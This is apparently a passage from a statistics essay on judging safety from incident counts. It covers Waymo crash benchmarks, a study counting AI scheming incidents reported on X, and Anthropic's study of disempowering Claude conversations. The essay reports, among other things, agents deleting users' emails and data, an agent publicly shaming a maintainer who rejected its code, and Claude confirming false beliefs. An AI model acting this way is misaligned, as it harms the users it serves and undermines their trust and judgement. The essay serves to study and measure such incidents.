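Waymo's total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, so almost two thirds of the mileage dates from the following twelve months. The mix of cities also changed. Phoenix accounted for 48% of the miles up to June 2025 but 23% of those in the second quarter of 2026. Los Angeles's share rose from 17% to 30% and Austin's from 3% to 10%, and the data first included Atlanta in 2026. Human benchmarks range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the overall benchmark depends heavily on this mix.

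The cars and their software changed too. Waymo retired its first driverless fleet, of Chrysler Pacificas, in May 2023 and continued with Jaguar I-PACEs. It pools data from all software versions because smaller samples would have less statistical power, and it notes that researchers routinely pool data from several manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect of the service, but that average is weak evidence of how safe the version now on the road is.

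Empty cars also lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving, because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger by the third quarter of 2026. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% below the benchmark, so empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

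### Dynamic benchmarks

To deal with changes in where and when the cars drive, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, proposed a form of standardisation. All five worked at Waymo. They divide driving into slices, such as neighbourhoods or times of day, and average the human crash rates with Waymo's mileage as the weights:

dynamic benchmark = Σ(m_s × λ_s) / Σ m_s

Here λ_s is the human crash rate in slice s, and m_s is the number of miles Waymo drove there. The result estimates how often human drivers would have crashed if they had split their miles across the slices as Waymo did.

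Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 5 by night. If a robotaxi fleet drives 80% of its miles by day, the human benchmark for the same mix is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. If the fleet later drives half its miles at night, the benchmark rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. A fleet with 2.8 crashes per million miles on the later mix would have a crash rate 20% lower than the human benchmark, but would look 8% worse than human drivers if compared with the old benchmark.

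Epidemiologists call this indirect standardisation. It requires human crash rates for every slice but only mileage for Waymo, which is useful because a single neighbourhood rarely has enough Waymo crashes to estimate a rate.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and found that Waymo drove more in busy commercial areas, while human mileage was spread more evenly. The adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. It made no clear difference for serious crashes in Los Angeles.

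The time-of-day adjustment covers only San Francisco and uses human data from 2016, because the usual mileage figures are annual averages. The last column of this table compares each period's human injury-crash rate with the average for the whole day:

| Time | Share of Waymo miles | Share of human miles | Relative injury-crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.16 |
| 6 to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.68 |
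| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.99 |
| 3:30 to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.04 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.16 |

Multiplying the Waymo shares by the relative rates and adding the results gives 1.05, so adjusting for Waymo's hours raises the injury benchmark by 5%. The increase is 16% for airbag crashes. Waymo's public comparison adjusts for place but not for time. The two adjustments cannot simply be multiplied together, since some streets may be dangerous only at night.

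The adjustment for place changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. The dynamic benchmark was then below the citywide one, so an unadjusted comparison would have made Waymo look safer relative to human drivers than it was. The service later expanded into the northeast of the city, where people crash more often, and the adjustment rose above 1 and levelled off.

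Similarly, in Phoenix, the Pacificas drove their 909,000 miles in the suburb of Chandler, where the adjustment for police-reported crashes was only 1%. The adjustment was 14% for the I-PACEs, which also served downtown. An unadjusted comparison of the two fleets' crash rates would therefore have been biased against the newer I-PACEs.

According to Waymo's release notes, the adjustment had raised the injury benchmark across all the cities from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles by July 2024. In the unadjusted comparison, confounding had mostly made Waymo's advantage look smaller than it was.

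Some of the extra human crashes in busy areas may come from drunk or tired drivers rather than harder streets. The dynamic benchmark still estimates how many crashes people would have had on those miles, but it does not measure driving difficulty alone. Chen and colleagues also warn that their coarse cells may hide differences between streets, which would make the adjustment too small. They did not adjust for weather, season or day of the week.

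### Testing whether the rate stayed constant

Waymo's main page doesn't give quarterly rates, but they can be calculated from its successive releases. Multiplying a city's crash rate by its mileage gives almost exactly a whole number, which is the crash count. Subtracting one release's totals from the next release's gives the crashes and miles for the period between them.

The first row below uses Waymo's data through September 2025, described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The city figures come from Waymo's page. The other rows use Waymo's releases for December 2025 and March 2026 and its latest release. They show injury crashes and millions of miles.

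| Period | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin | All four | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 33 in 56.5 | 34 in 38.8 | 23 in 25.5 | 4 in 6.3 | 94 in 127.2 | 0.74 |
| October–December 2025 | 7 in 12.1 | 7 in 14.7 | 11 in 12.4 | 3 in 4.4 | 28 in 43.6 | 0.64 |
| January–March 2026 | 6 in 11.9 | 6 in 13.6 | 13 in 14.0 | 4 in 5.1 | 29 in 44.5 | 0.65 |
| April–June 2026 | 6 in 11.6 | 8 in 15.3 | 11 in 15.3 | 0 in 5.3 | 25 in 47.5 | 0.53 |

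Atlanta is missing because its whole history entered the data at once, in the March 2026 release. A late correction to an old crash report would also appear in the wrong quarter, but the counts are probably close to correct.

The crash rate seems to fall, but it varies no more across the four periods than it would if crashes were independent and the rate were constant. A constant rate would be 176 crashes in 262.7 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles, and the expected counts for the four periods would be 85.2, 29.2, 29.8 and 31.8. The chi-squared statistic is the squared difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over the periods. It is 2.4 here, and would average 3 for four periods if crashes were independent and the rate were constant. The dispersion factor is therefore 2.4 / 3 = 0.8.

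Testing all sixteen cells, with each city allowed its own rate, gives a statistic of 9.3. Chance alone would give 12 on average, or 3 per city. The result is similar for airbag crashes. Waymo had 34 by June 2025, according to Understanding AI, and later releases imply 5, 9, 17 and 13 over the next four quarters in the same cities. Variation that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

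This is reassuring about false precision, but the test could miss a moderate change. It also treats the five years to September 2025 as one period, and a bad week after a software update might not show up in quarterly totals.

Comparing the first row with the other three combined gives a ratio of 0.82 (interval 0.61 to 1.10). This ratio may also be confounded, because Los Angeles, where Waymo's crash rate is the highest of the four cities, went from 20% of the miles to 31%. Stratifying by city with the Mantel-Haenszel method gives 0.77 (0.57 to 1.05).

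The streets Waymo drove on within each city also changed. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate fell by 45%, from 0.88 to 0.48. The human benchmark was 7.9 for the miles up to September 2025, and the later release implies 5.6 for the miles added since. If Waymo used the same human data in both releases, the new miles were on much safer streets. Using the number of crashes expected of human drivers in place of miles, again city by city, gives a ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.19. These data are consistent with anything from an improvement of about a third to a somewhat worse crash record.

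### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged for themselves which ones a person would have reported to the police, rather than relying on Waymo's selection. Teoh and Kidd had worked with Waymo before, writing a checklist for such studies with its researchers.

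IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers started with federal reports from all the robotaxi companies, then removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. Of the 736 remaining crashes in which the automation was on, they classed 22% as serious enough for a police report. A crash in which an airbag deployed qualified, but one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene did not. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage.

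Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68%, with a Poisson interval of about 60% to 75% based on Waymo's count. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS used human data from the same years as the robotaxi data, so this agreement is good evidence that the age of Waymo's benchmark matters little.

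The results differ more by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Incomplete police records may partly explain the smaller gap in San Francisco. According to Waymo's release notes, police in California underreport crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer. But this also affects Los Angeles, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

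In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was too small to show that Waymo drives worse there. Waymo began limited operation in the city only in 2024, and by June 2025, six months after the study period, it had driven 3.2 million miles there. At the overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, that distance would produce 13 crashes, and a result 4% above the benchmark would have an interval from about 40% below it to 80% above it. The study covered fewer miles, so its interval must be wider. In Waymo's later data, with 21 million miles, injury crashes in Austin are 84% below the benchmark.

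### Partial pooling between cities and periods

Austin illustrates a common difficulty with small groups. Analysing each city alone gives very uncertain rates, while pooling them all assumes that the cities are identical. A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling. Each city has its own rate, but the rates are assumed to come from a common distribution, whose spread is estimated from the data. The estimates then move towards the overall average, and they move further for cities with less data.

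A simple version works with Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026. The rates in the five cities vary slightly more than chance would predict, with a chi-squared statistic of 6.2 where the average would be 4. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for Poisson data, this much extra variation gives the formula

estimated rate = (60 + crashes) / (89 + millions of miles)

The model adds 89 million imaginary miles to each city's record, with crashes at the overall average rate. Atlanta had 7 crashes in 8.6 million miles, or 0.81 per million. Adding the imaginary miles and their 60 crashes lowers its rate to 67 / 97.6 = 0.69. Austin's rate rises from 0.52 to 0.65, while Phoenix's, based on 92 million real miles, rises only from 0.56 to 0.62. The overall average gets more weight in cities with less data, 91% in Atlanta compared with 49% in Phoenix.

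The number 89 is very uncertain, because five cities provide little information about how much cities differ in general. A full Bayesian model would account for this by averaging over many plausible values.

Periods can be a second level of the same model:

ln(expected crashes) = ln(miles) + a + city effect + period effect

The model estimates the spread of the city effects separately from the spread of the period effects. If crash rates differed greatly between periods, the model would pool them only slightly and give a wider interval for a future quarter. Waymo's quarterly rates vary no more than expected by chance, so the estimated period spread would be close to zero and the model would pool the quarters almost completely.

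The UK AI Security Institute applies the same idea to language-model tests in a framework called HiBayES. The framework groups questions into tasks and tasks into broader subjects, and its statistical model shares information between them as described here for cities.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies much more between cities than its crash rate does. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, a gap too large to be due to chance. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, but the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers, so it strongly influences the overall reduction, which is 82% with the city included and 73% without it.

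### Which conclusions hold up

Waymo's cars almost certainly have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver in the same cities. The difference would disappear only if the human benchmark were 5.6 times too high. Removing the correction for unreported crashes reduces Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%, and also removing the adjustment for place, at its July 2024 size, reduces it to about 66%. With a dispersion factor of 4, far above anything in the quarterly data, the interval around that last figure would be 55% to 75%. The percentage is therefore much less certain than the published interval suggests.

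The conclusion about serious injuries is also robust. Waymo's figures imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction, with an interval of about 85% to 99%. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. All 3 crashes were already in the September 2025 release.

Newer cars are unlikely to explain the result. Waymo describes an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the 82% figure does not apply to a careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi.

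The evidence is weaker for some kinds of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's total, were only 48% below it. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with the 13 predicted by the benchmark, and the difference could be due to chance. The data are also not enough to show that recent software is safer than older software, or that Waymo will do equally well in places with snow, which its current cities lack.

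Fatal crashes are too rare for any firm conclusion, so Waymo does not report them separately. If human drivers on these streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's total distance and would have one or none about a quarter of the time. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. If that were Waymo's only fatal crash, the company would have to reach about 560 million miles without a second one before the 95% interval excluded the assumed human rate.

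The benchmark for fatal crashes is also uncertain. In Los Angeles, the 90% interval for Chen and colleagues' adjustment to it runs from a 28% decrease to a 15% increase. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is a company's simulation of selected crashes and cannot replace a measured rate.

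## Reported AI scheming incidents on X, October 2025 to March 2026

In *Scheming in the wild*, published in April for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. The study counts 65 incidents in the first month of data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Anyone can calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage. For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for their users, outsiders can often count failures but not the uses that led to them, and this study had that limitation.

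### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts, which show what the AI system wrote and not just what a user says about it. A cheap language model then discarded the 94.6% of posts that seemed unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420.

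A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include clear evidence of behaviour that looked more like scheming, or something related, than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or more.

In a test on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the test was small and used posts the researchers chose themselves, so it cannot show how often the model wrongly accepts a post when only about 1 in 200 qualifies. If the model accepted just 0.1% of the posts that don't qualify, about 180 of the 895 would be errors.

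The researchers then removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. One story, about an agent called OpenClaw that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. The researchers inspected every group of three or more posts and corrected some, for example by separating six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted data. The final count was 698 incidents.

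Many of these incidents do not meet the strict definition of scheming, because the study also counts behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. Three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a small change in how well users document such cases could change the total considerably. Only one incident scored 8. In it, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code.

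### A trend tested with three models

Shaffer Shane and colleagues first compared the daily counts in the first and last 32 days. Of the 1,024 possible pairs of one early and one late day, the late day had more incidents in nearly all of them, which gives p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹². They then fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days:

ln(μ) = a + bt

μ is the expected number of incidents on day t. The estimated b was 0.013 (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴²), which means μ grew by 1.3% a day, or about 47% a month.

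People might simply have been posting more about AI, so the researchers added two daily post counts to the regression, one of posts that passed the first screening and one of negative posts about AI. The trend fell to 0.008, or about 27% a month, and p rose to 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Finally, because the counts varied more than a Poisson model allows, they fitted a negative binomial model and got p = 0.006.

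That last step made the p-value about nine million times larger. The models differ in how much they expect a day's count to vary around its mean:

| Model | Variance of a day's count |
|---|---|
| Poisson | μ |
| Quasi-Poisson | φμ |
| Negative binomial | μ + αμ² |

In the quasi-Poisson model, φ is the dispersion factor, measured here around the fitted trend, and standard errors are multiplied by √φ as before. The negative binomial model assumes that the underlying rate varies at random from day to day, and α sets how much. If α is 0.2, a daily count with an expected value of 10 has a variance of 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. The extra variance grows with the square of the mean, so busy days get less weight than in the other two models.

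The study reports a dispersion factor of 1.80, which is too small to explain the jump to 0.006. A p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a z-score of 6.18. Dividing by √1.80 gives 4.60, and p is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶. A p-value of 0.006 corresponds to z = 2.75, which would require a dispersion factor of about 5:

(6.18 / 2.75)² = 5.05

The refit must therefore have assumed much more variation than the study reports, or differed in some unstated way.

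The negative binomial refit may have used a software default for α, which would fit the numbers closely. At the average of 4.6 incidents a day, a dispersion factor of 1.80 implies α = 0.80 / 4.6, or about 0.17. With that value, the negative binomial model would give nearly the same result as the quasi-Poisson. But one standard way of fitting the model in statsmodels, a common Python package, sets α to 1 unless the user changes it. For counts that grew as these did, α = 1 makes the variance of the estimated trend about five times as large as in the Poisson model, which would produce a p-value of about 0.006. The researchers processed their data in Python but did not report α, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, the refit overstated the variation, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ is the better p-value as long as the days are independent.

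Abraham, Chen and colleagues, including Mylius, disclose a similar choice in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They studied incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Their Poisson model had a dispersion factor of 1.85. They set α to 1.5 by hand, although 0.5 fitted the data better, because a later step in the analysis worked poorly with small values. The observed variance was then only 0.48 times the variance the model predicted, so the standard errors were too large.

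### Days that resemble their neighbours

None of the tests in the scheming study accounts for autocorrelation, although product launches make it likely. The study lists releases in nearly every month it covers, including OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. People keep using a new agent for weeks, so a launch can raise the count for many days in a row.

Viral posts probably have a similar effect. The story about the deleted emails circulated for 17 days, and in that time other users may have watched their own agents more closely and posted about behaviour they would otherwise have ignored. Each such post would count as a separate incident, because removing duplicates only eliminates copies of the same story.

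Autocorrelation increases the variance of an average, or of a slow trend, by a factor of roughly

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring days, ρ₂ the correlation between days two apart, and so on. The study does not report these correlations, but its dispersion factor limits them. Of the 1.80 units of variance, 1.00 is Poisson chance, which is independent from day to day. Only the other 0.80, or 44% of the total, can carry over.

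The effect then depends on how long a departure from the trend lasts. The table below assumes that it shrinks by a fixed percentage each day and applies the correction to the trend with controls:

| Daily shrinkage | Increase in variance | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 3.3 | 0.0008 |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 9.0 times | 1.5 | 0.13 |

If a departure shrinks by 10% a day, half of it remains after about a week. The effect of a major launch could easily last that long, so the published p-values greatly overstate the evidence that incidents grew faster than discussion. The evidence that incidents rose at all is stronger. Without the controls, z is 10.2 after the correction for overdispersion, and it would still be 3.4 in the last row of the table.

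Researchers with the daily counts could estimate the autocorrelation instead of assuming it. Newey-West standard errors, named after the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, add up the products of deviations at different distances in time. For the total of a series, the variance is

γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k / (L + 1)) γₖ

γ₀ is the sum of squared deviations, γₖ is the sum of the products of deviations k periods apart, and k runs from 1 to a chosen limit, L. The weights decrease as k increases, which keeps the variance from becoming negative.

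The invented chatbot with twelve weekly failure counts can serve as an example. Its sums are γ₀ = 2,326, γ₁ = 1,738 and γ₂ = 1,308. With L = 2, the variance is

2,326 + 2 × (⅔ × 1,738 + ⅓ × 1,308) = 5,515

The standard error of the total rises from 48 failures to 74, and the z-score against the promised limit falls from 1.25 to 0.81. In a regression on time, the same method gives more weight to days near the beginning and end, because they influence the slope most.

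The result depends on L. A common rule of thumb, 4 × (n / 100)^(2/9), sets L at about four days for a series of 152 days, which would miss most of the effect of a launch that raised the count for weeks.

Another way to estimate the standard error is a block bootstrap. It draws blocks of consecutive days, perhaps two weeks long, at random and with replacement until it has a new series of the original length. Each day keeps its date and post counts. The method repeats this thousands of times, fits the trend each time, and uses the spread of the fitted trends as the standard error. An ordinary bootstrap draws single days instead, which breaks up runs of similar days. The scheming data contain only about eleven separate two-week blocks, so even a block bootstrap would give a rough standard error.

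Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, likewise accounted for records that share a source. In their catalogue of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities, 81 of the 336 records in which an agent acted (24%) involved actual harm. The 95% interval was 20% to 29% when they treated the records as independent, and 15% to 38% when they resampled records from the same website together.

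The best-known demonstration of what happens when researchers ignore autocorrelation is an economics paper by Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan, *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004). They examined a method that compares the change in places that adopt a law with the change in places that do not. Using about two decades of data on women's wages in US states, they assigned made-up laws to random states and dates, then tested whether the laws had affected wages. Since the laws did not exist, about 5% of the tests should have been significant at the 5% level, but up to 45% were when they used the usual standard errors.

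This happened because wages in a state change slowly from year to year. Bertrand and her co-authors found that a block bootstrap works well if it resamples whole states and there are enough of them. They also found that averaging each state's data into one figure for the period before the law and one for the period after works even with few states. Neither remedy is available for the scheming data, which come from a single platform and are therefore like data from one state.

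Later counts also suggest long swings. The centre continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The difference of 148 is almost seven times its Poisson standard error, so chance cannot explain it if incidents are independent. If the earlier growth of 47% a month had continued from the 319 incidents in February and March, July would have had more than 1,900. Unless the observatory changed its methods, growth must have slowed sharply or stopped.

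### What else could have raised the count

Even a perfect significance test could show only that reported incidents increased. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that people post

A 70% increase in each would be enough, because 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 = 4.9. Only the middle quantity measures how safe the systems are.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changes in posting could explain the rise in incidents. Their main reply is that incidents grew faster than discussion. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. For every 1,000 posts that passed the screening, there were 2.1 incidents in the first month and 6.0 in the last.

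This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that people just posted more about AI in general. But the volume of posts is a poor proxy for exposure. A programmer who switches from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an agent work for hours gives the AI many more chances to misbehave, but may not post more. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that software developers had posted most of the year's cases. If use shifted from chatbots to agents, the overall incident rate could rise without either becoming less safe. The next section separates this kind of change in mix from other causes.

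Controlling for discussion can also hide a real change. If more incidents lead to more discussion, the regression attributes some of the increase in incidents to the discussion they caused. The trend with controls could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of safety.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to compare incidents with use directly. They built an incident index from media reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and a use index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 incidents rose 3.8-fold and use 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The decline appeared in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources. The comparison has only three yearly points, and a growing share of incidents may have gone unreported.

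If AI use had kept growing at that pace, it would have increased about 1.6-fold in the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. That would leave a threefold rise in reported incidents per use. But the relevant exposure is probably agent use, which may have grown much faster. Agent use would have had to grow 4.9-fold in those four months to explain the whole rise. This is possible, since the paper dates OpenClaw's release to November, after the study period began, but no public figures can confirm it.

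### Modelling exposure and reporting delay

The study by Abraham and colleagues is a more elaborate attempt to supply missing exposure. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the stars that programmers give to software projects on the website GitHub. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every two years. Their model was

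ln(μ) = ln(exposure) + a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × media

An exposure term such as ln(miles) in the crash models is called an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. The scheming study instead estimates coefficients for its post counts, so its model adjusts for discussion but does not produce a rate of incidents per post. The media term is the number of Google searches for "deepfake". A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12).

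In the last eight months of data, deepfake incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk was close to average because the exposure index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per use really fell. Stars show how many programmers were interested in a tool, which may have little to do with how many deepfakes people made with it.

They also corrected for reporting delay, the time between an incident and its appearance in the database, which makes recent months look safer than they were. The correction, called nowcasting, divides a recent count by the share of incidents usually recorded by that point. If only 20% of a month's incidents are normally recorded by the end of that month, 4 recorded incidents give an estimate of 20. For deepfakes since 2021, half of the reports arrived within a day and 97.7% within four months. For self-driving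 cars, the average delay was 170 days.

Reporting delay cannot easily explain the rise in scheming incidents. The last month's count would have been too low because it missed posts made after 12 March about earlier incidents. Late posts about incidents before October would have raised the first month's count.

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could check the database against mandatory collision reports in California. Between 2019 and early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and at most 0.20 when one series was shifted by up to six months. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, press coverage raised the number of incidents in the database, while Cruise's actual collisions dropped almost to zero. The researchers concluded that statistical models of the database are not enough and that experts must interpret the counts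 with knowledge of how companies deploy the technology.

Posts on X might follow real events more closely than news reports do, but there is no official record of what AI agents do to check this against. Developers hold some of the missing data, such as how many tasks their agents perform each week. With those figures, researchers could calculate reported incidents per task, separately for agents and chatbots. They would still need to know what share of incidents users notice and post. A developer could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of its agents' sessions in each period and comparing the incidents it finds with the public reports.

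## Disempowering conversations with Claude, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, can sample conversations directly, whereas researchers who count incidents on social media do not know how many conversations those incidents came from. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 million conversations to estimate how often Claude might undermine a user's judgement. In a different set of conversations, they found that such cases became more common during 2025, a rise they could not fully explain.

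### What the classifiers measured

The study counts people as disempowered if they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them (reality distortion), judge whether the user is a good person (value judgement distortion), or write messages that the user sends to a partner word for word (action distortion).

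Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that appeared irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that may make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

The main estimate covers 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic, the figures for value judgements and actions were about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

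The binomial interval for the 0.076% runs from 0.072% to 0.080%, but classifier errors could matter far more than chance, as in the scheming study. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated as severe about 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screening, those errors could account for the whole count. In a test of only 50 conversations, its ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise.

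### A rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not repeat the December analysis for earlier months. It keeps conversations longer if users rate them with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The historical analysis used 563,612 of these rated conversations, with about 42,857 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November.

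The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew over the period, and it grew faster from around June 2025. Vulnerability increased the most of the four conditions, with moderate cases reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August and then fell part of the way back.

The researchers applied the same classifiers and instructions to every month, which is important for measuring a trend. If p is the true share of potentially disempowering conversations, then

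observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the proportion of such conversations that the classifier finds. If sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, a true rise from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 2.6% to 4.2%. Constant errors therefore make a rise look smaller but cannot create one.

The classifier's error rates can change even if the classifier stays the same. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2% while p stayed at 2%, the observed share would rise from 2.6% to 3.6%. This could happen if conversations became longer or more emotional, giving the classifier more material to misclassify. Longer conversations would also have more chances for real distortion, so the rate of distortion per conversation could rise while the rate per message stayed the same.

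### Separating mix from rates

During the year, software's share of rated conversations fell, while the six subjects with the most disempowerment potential, including mental health and personal relationships, all became more common. That shift alone would raise the overall rate. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rates within those six subjects also rose, so the shift cannot be the whole explanation.

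A decomposition can show how much of a rise comes from each source. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces the additive version to a 1955 paper by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. Economists still use it to separate changes in who is working from changes in what each kind of worker earns, as in *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026).

These invented figures show the method:

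| | Share of conversations | Disempowerment rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk subjects | 10%, then 15% | 8%, then 10% |
| Other subjects | 90%, then 85% | 1% throughout |
| All subjects | 100% | 1.70%, then 2.35% |

The overall rate rises by 0.65 percentage points. For the part due to mix, one multiplies each subject's change in share by its average rate over the two periods. For the part due to rates, one multiplies each change in rate by the subject's average share:

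Mix: (15% − 10%) × 9% + (85% − 90%) × 1% = 0.40 points
Rates: 12.5% × (10% − 8%) + 87.5% × (1% − 1%) = 0.25 points

The second part is also the change that remains after standardisation, the method behind Waymo's dynamic benchmarks, if both periods get the average mix.

The averages matter because the mix and the rates both changed. With the starting values as weights, the mix contributes 0.05 × (8% − 1%) = 0.35 points and the rates contribute 0.10 × 2% = 0.20 points. The remaining 0.10 points arise because the added high-risk conversations also had the higher rate. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, reports this interaction separately in its main analysis and splits it equally between the two parts in an alternative analysis. Splitting it equally here gives the 0.40 and 0.25 points above.

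The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the subjects. Suppose the high-risk conversations consist of general questions, with a rate of 5%, and personal crises, at 25%. If crises grow from 15% to 25% of this group, the group's rate rises from 8% to 10% even though the rate for each kind of conversation stays the same. A decomposition that separated the two kinds would attribute all 0.65 points to mix. Rising rates within broad subjects therefore do not prove that Claude began to respond differently.

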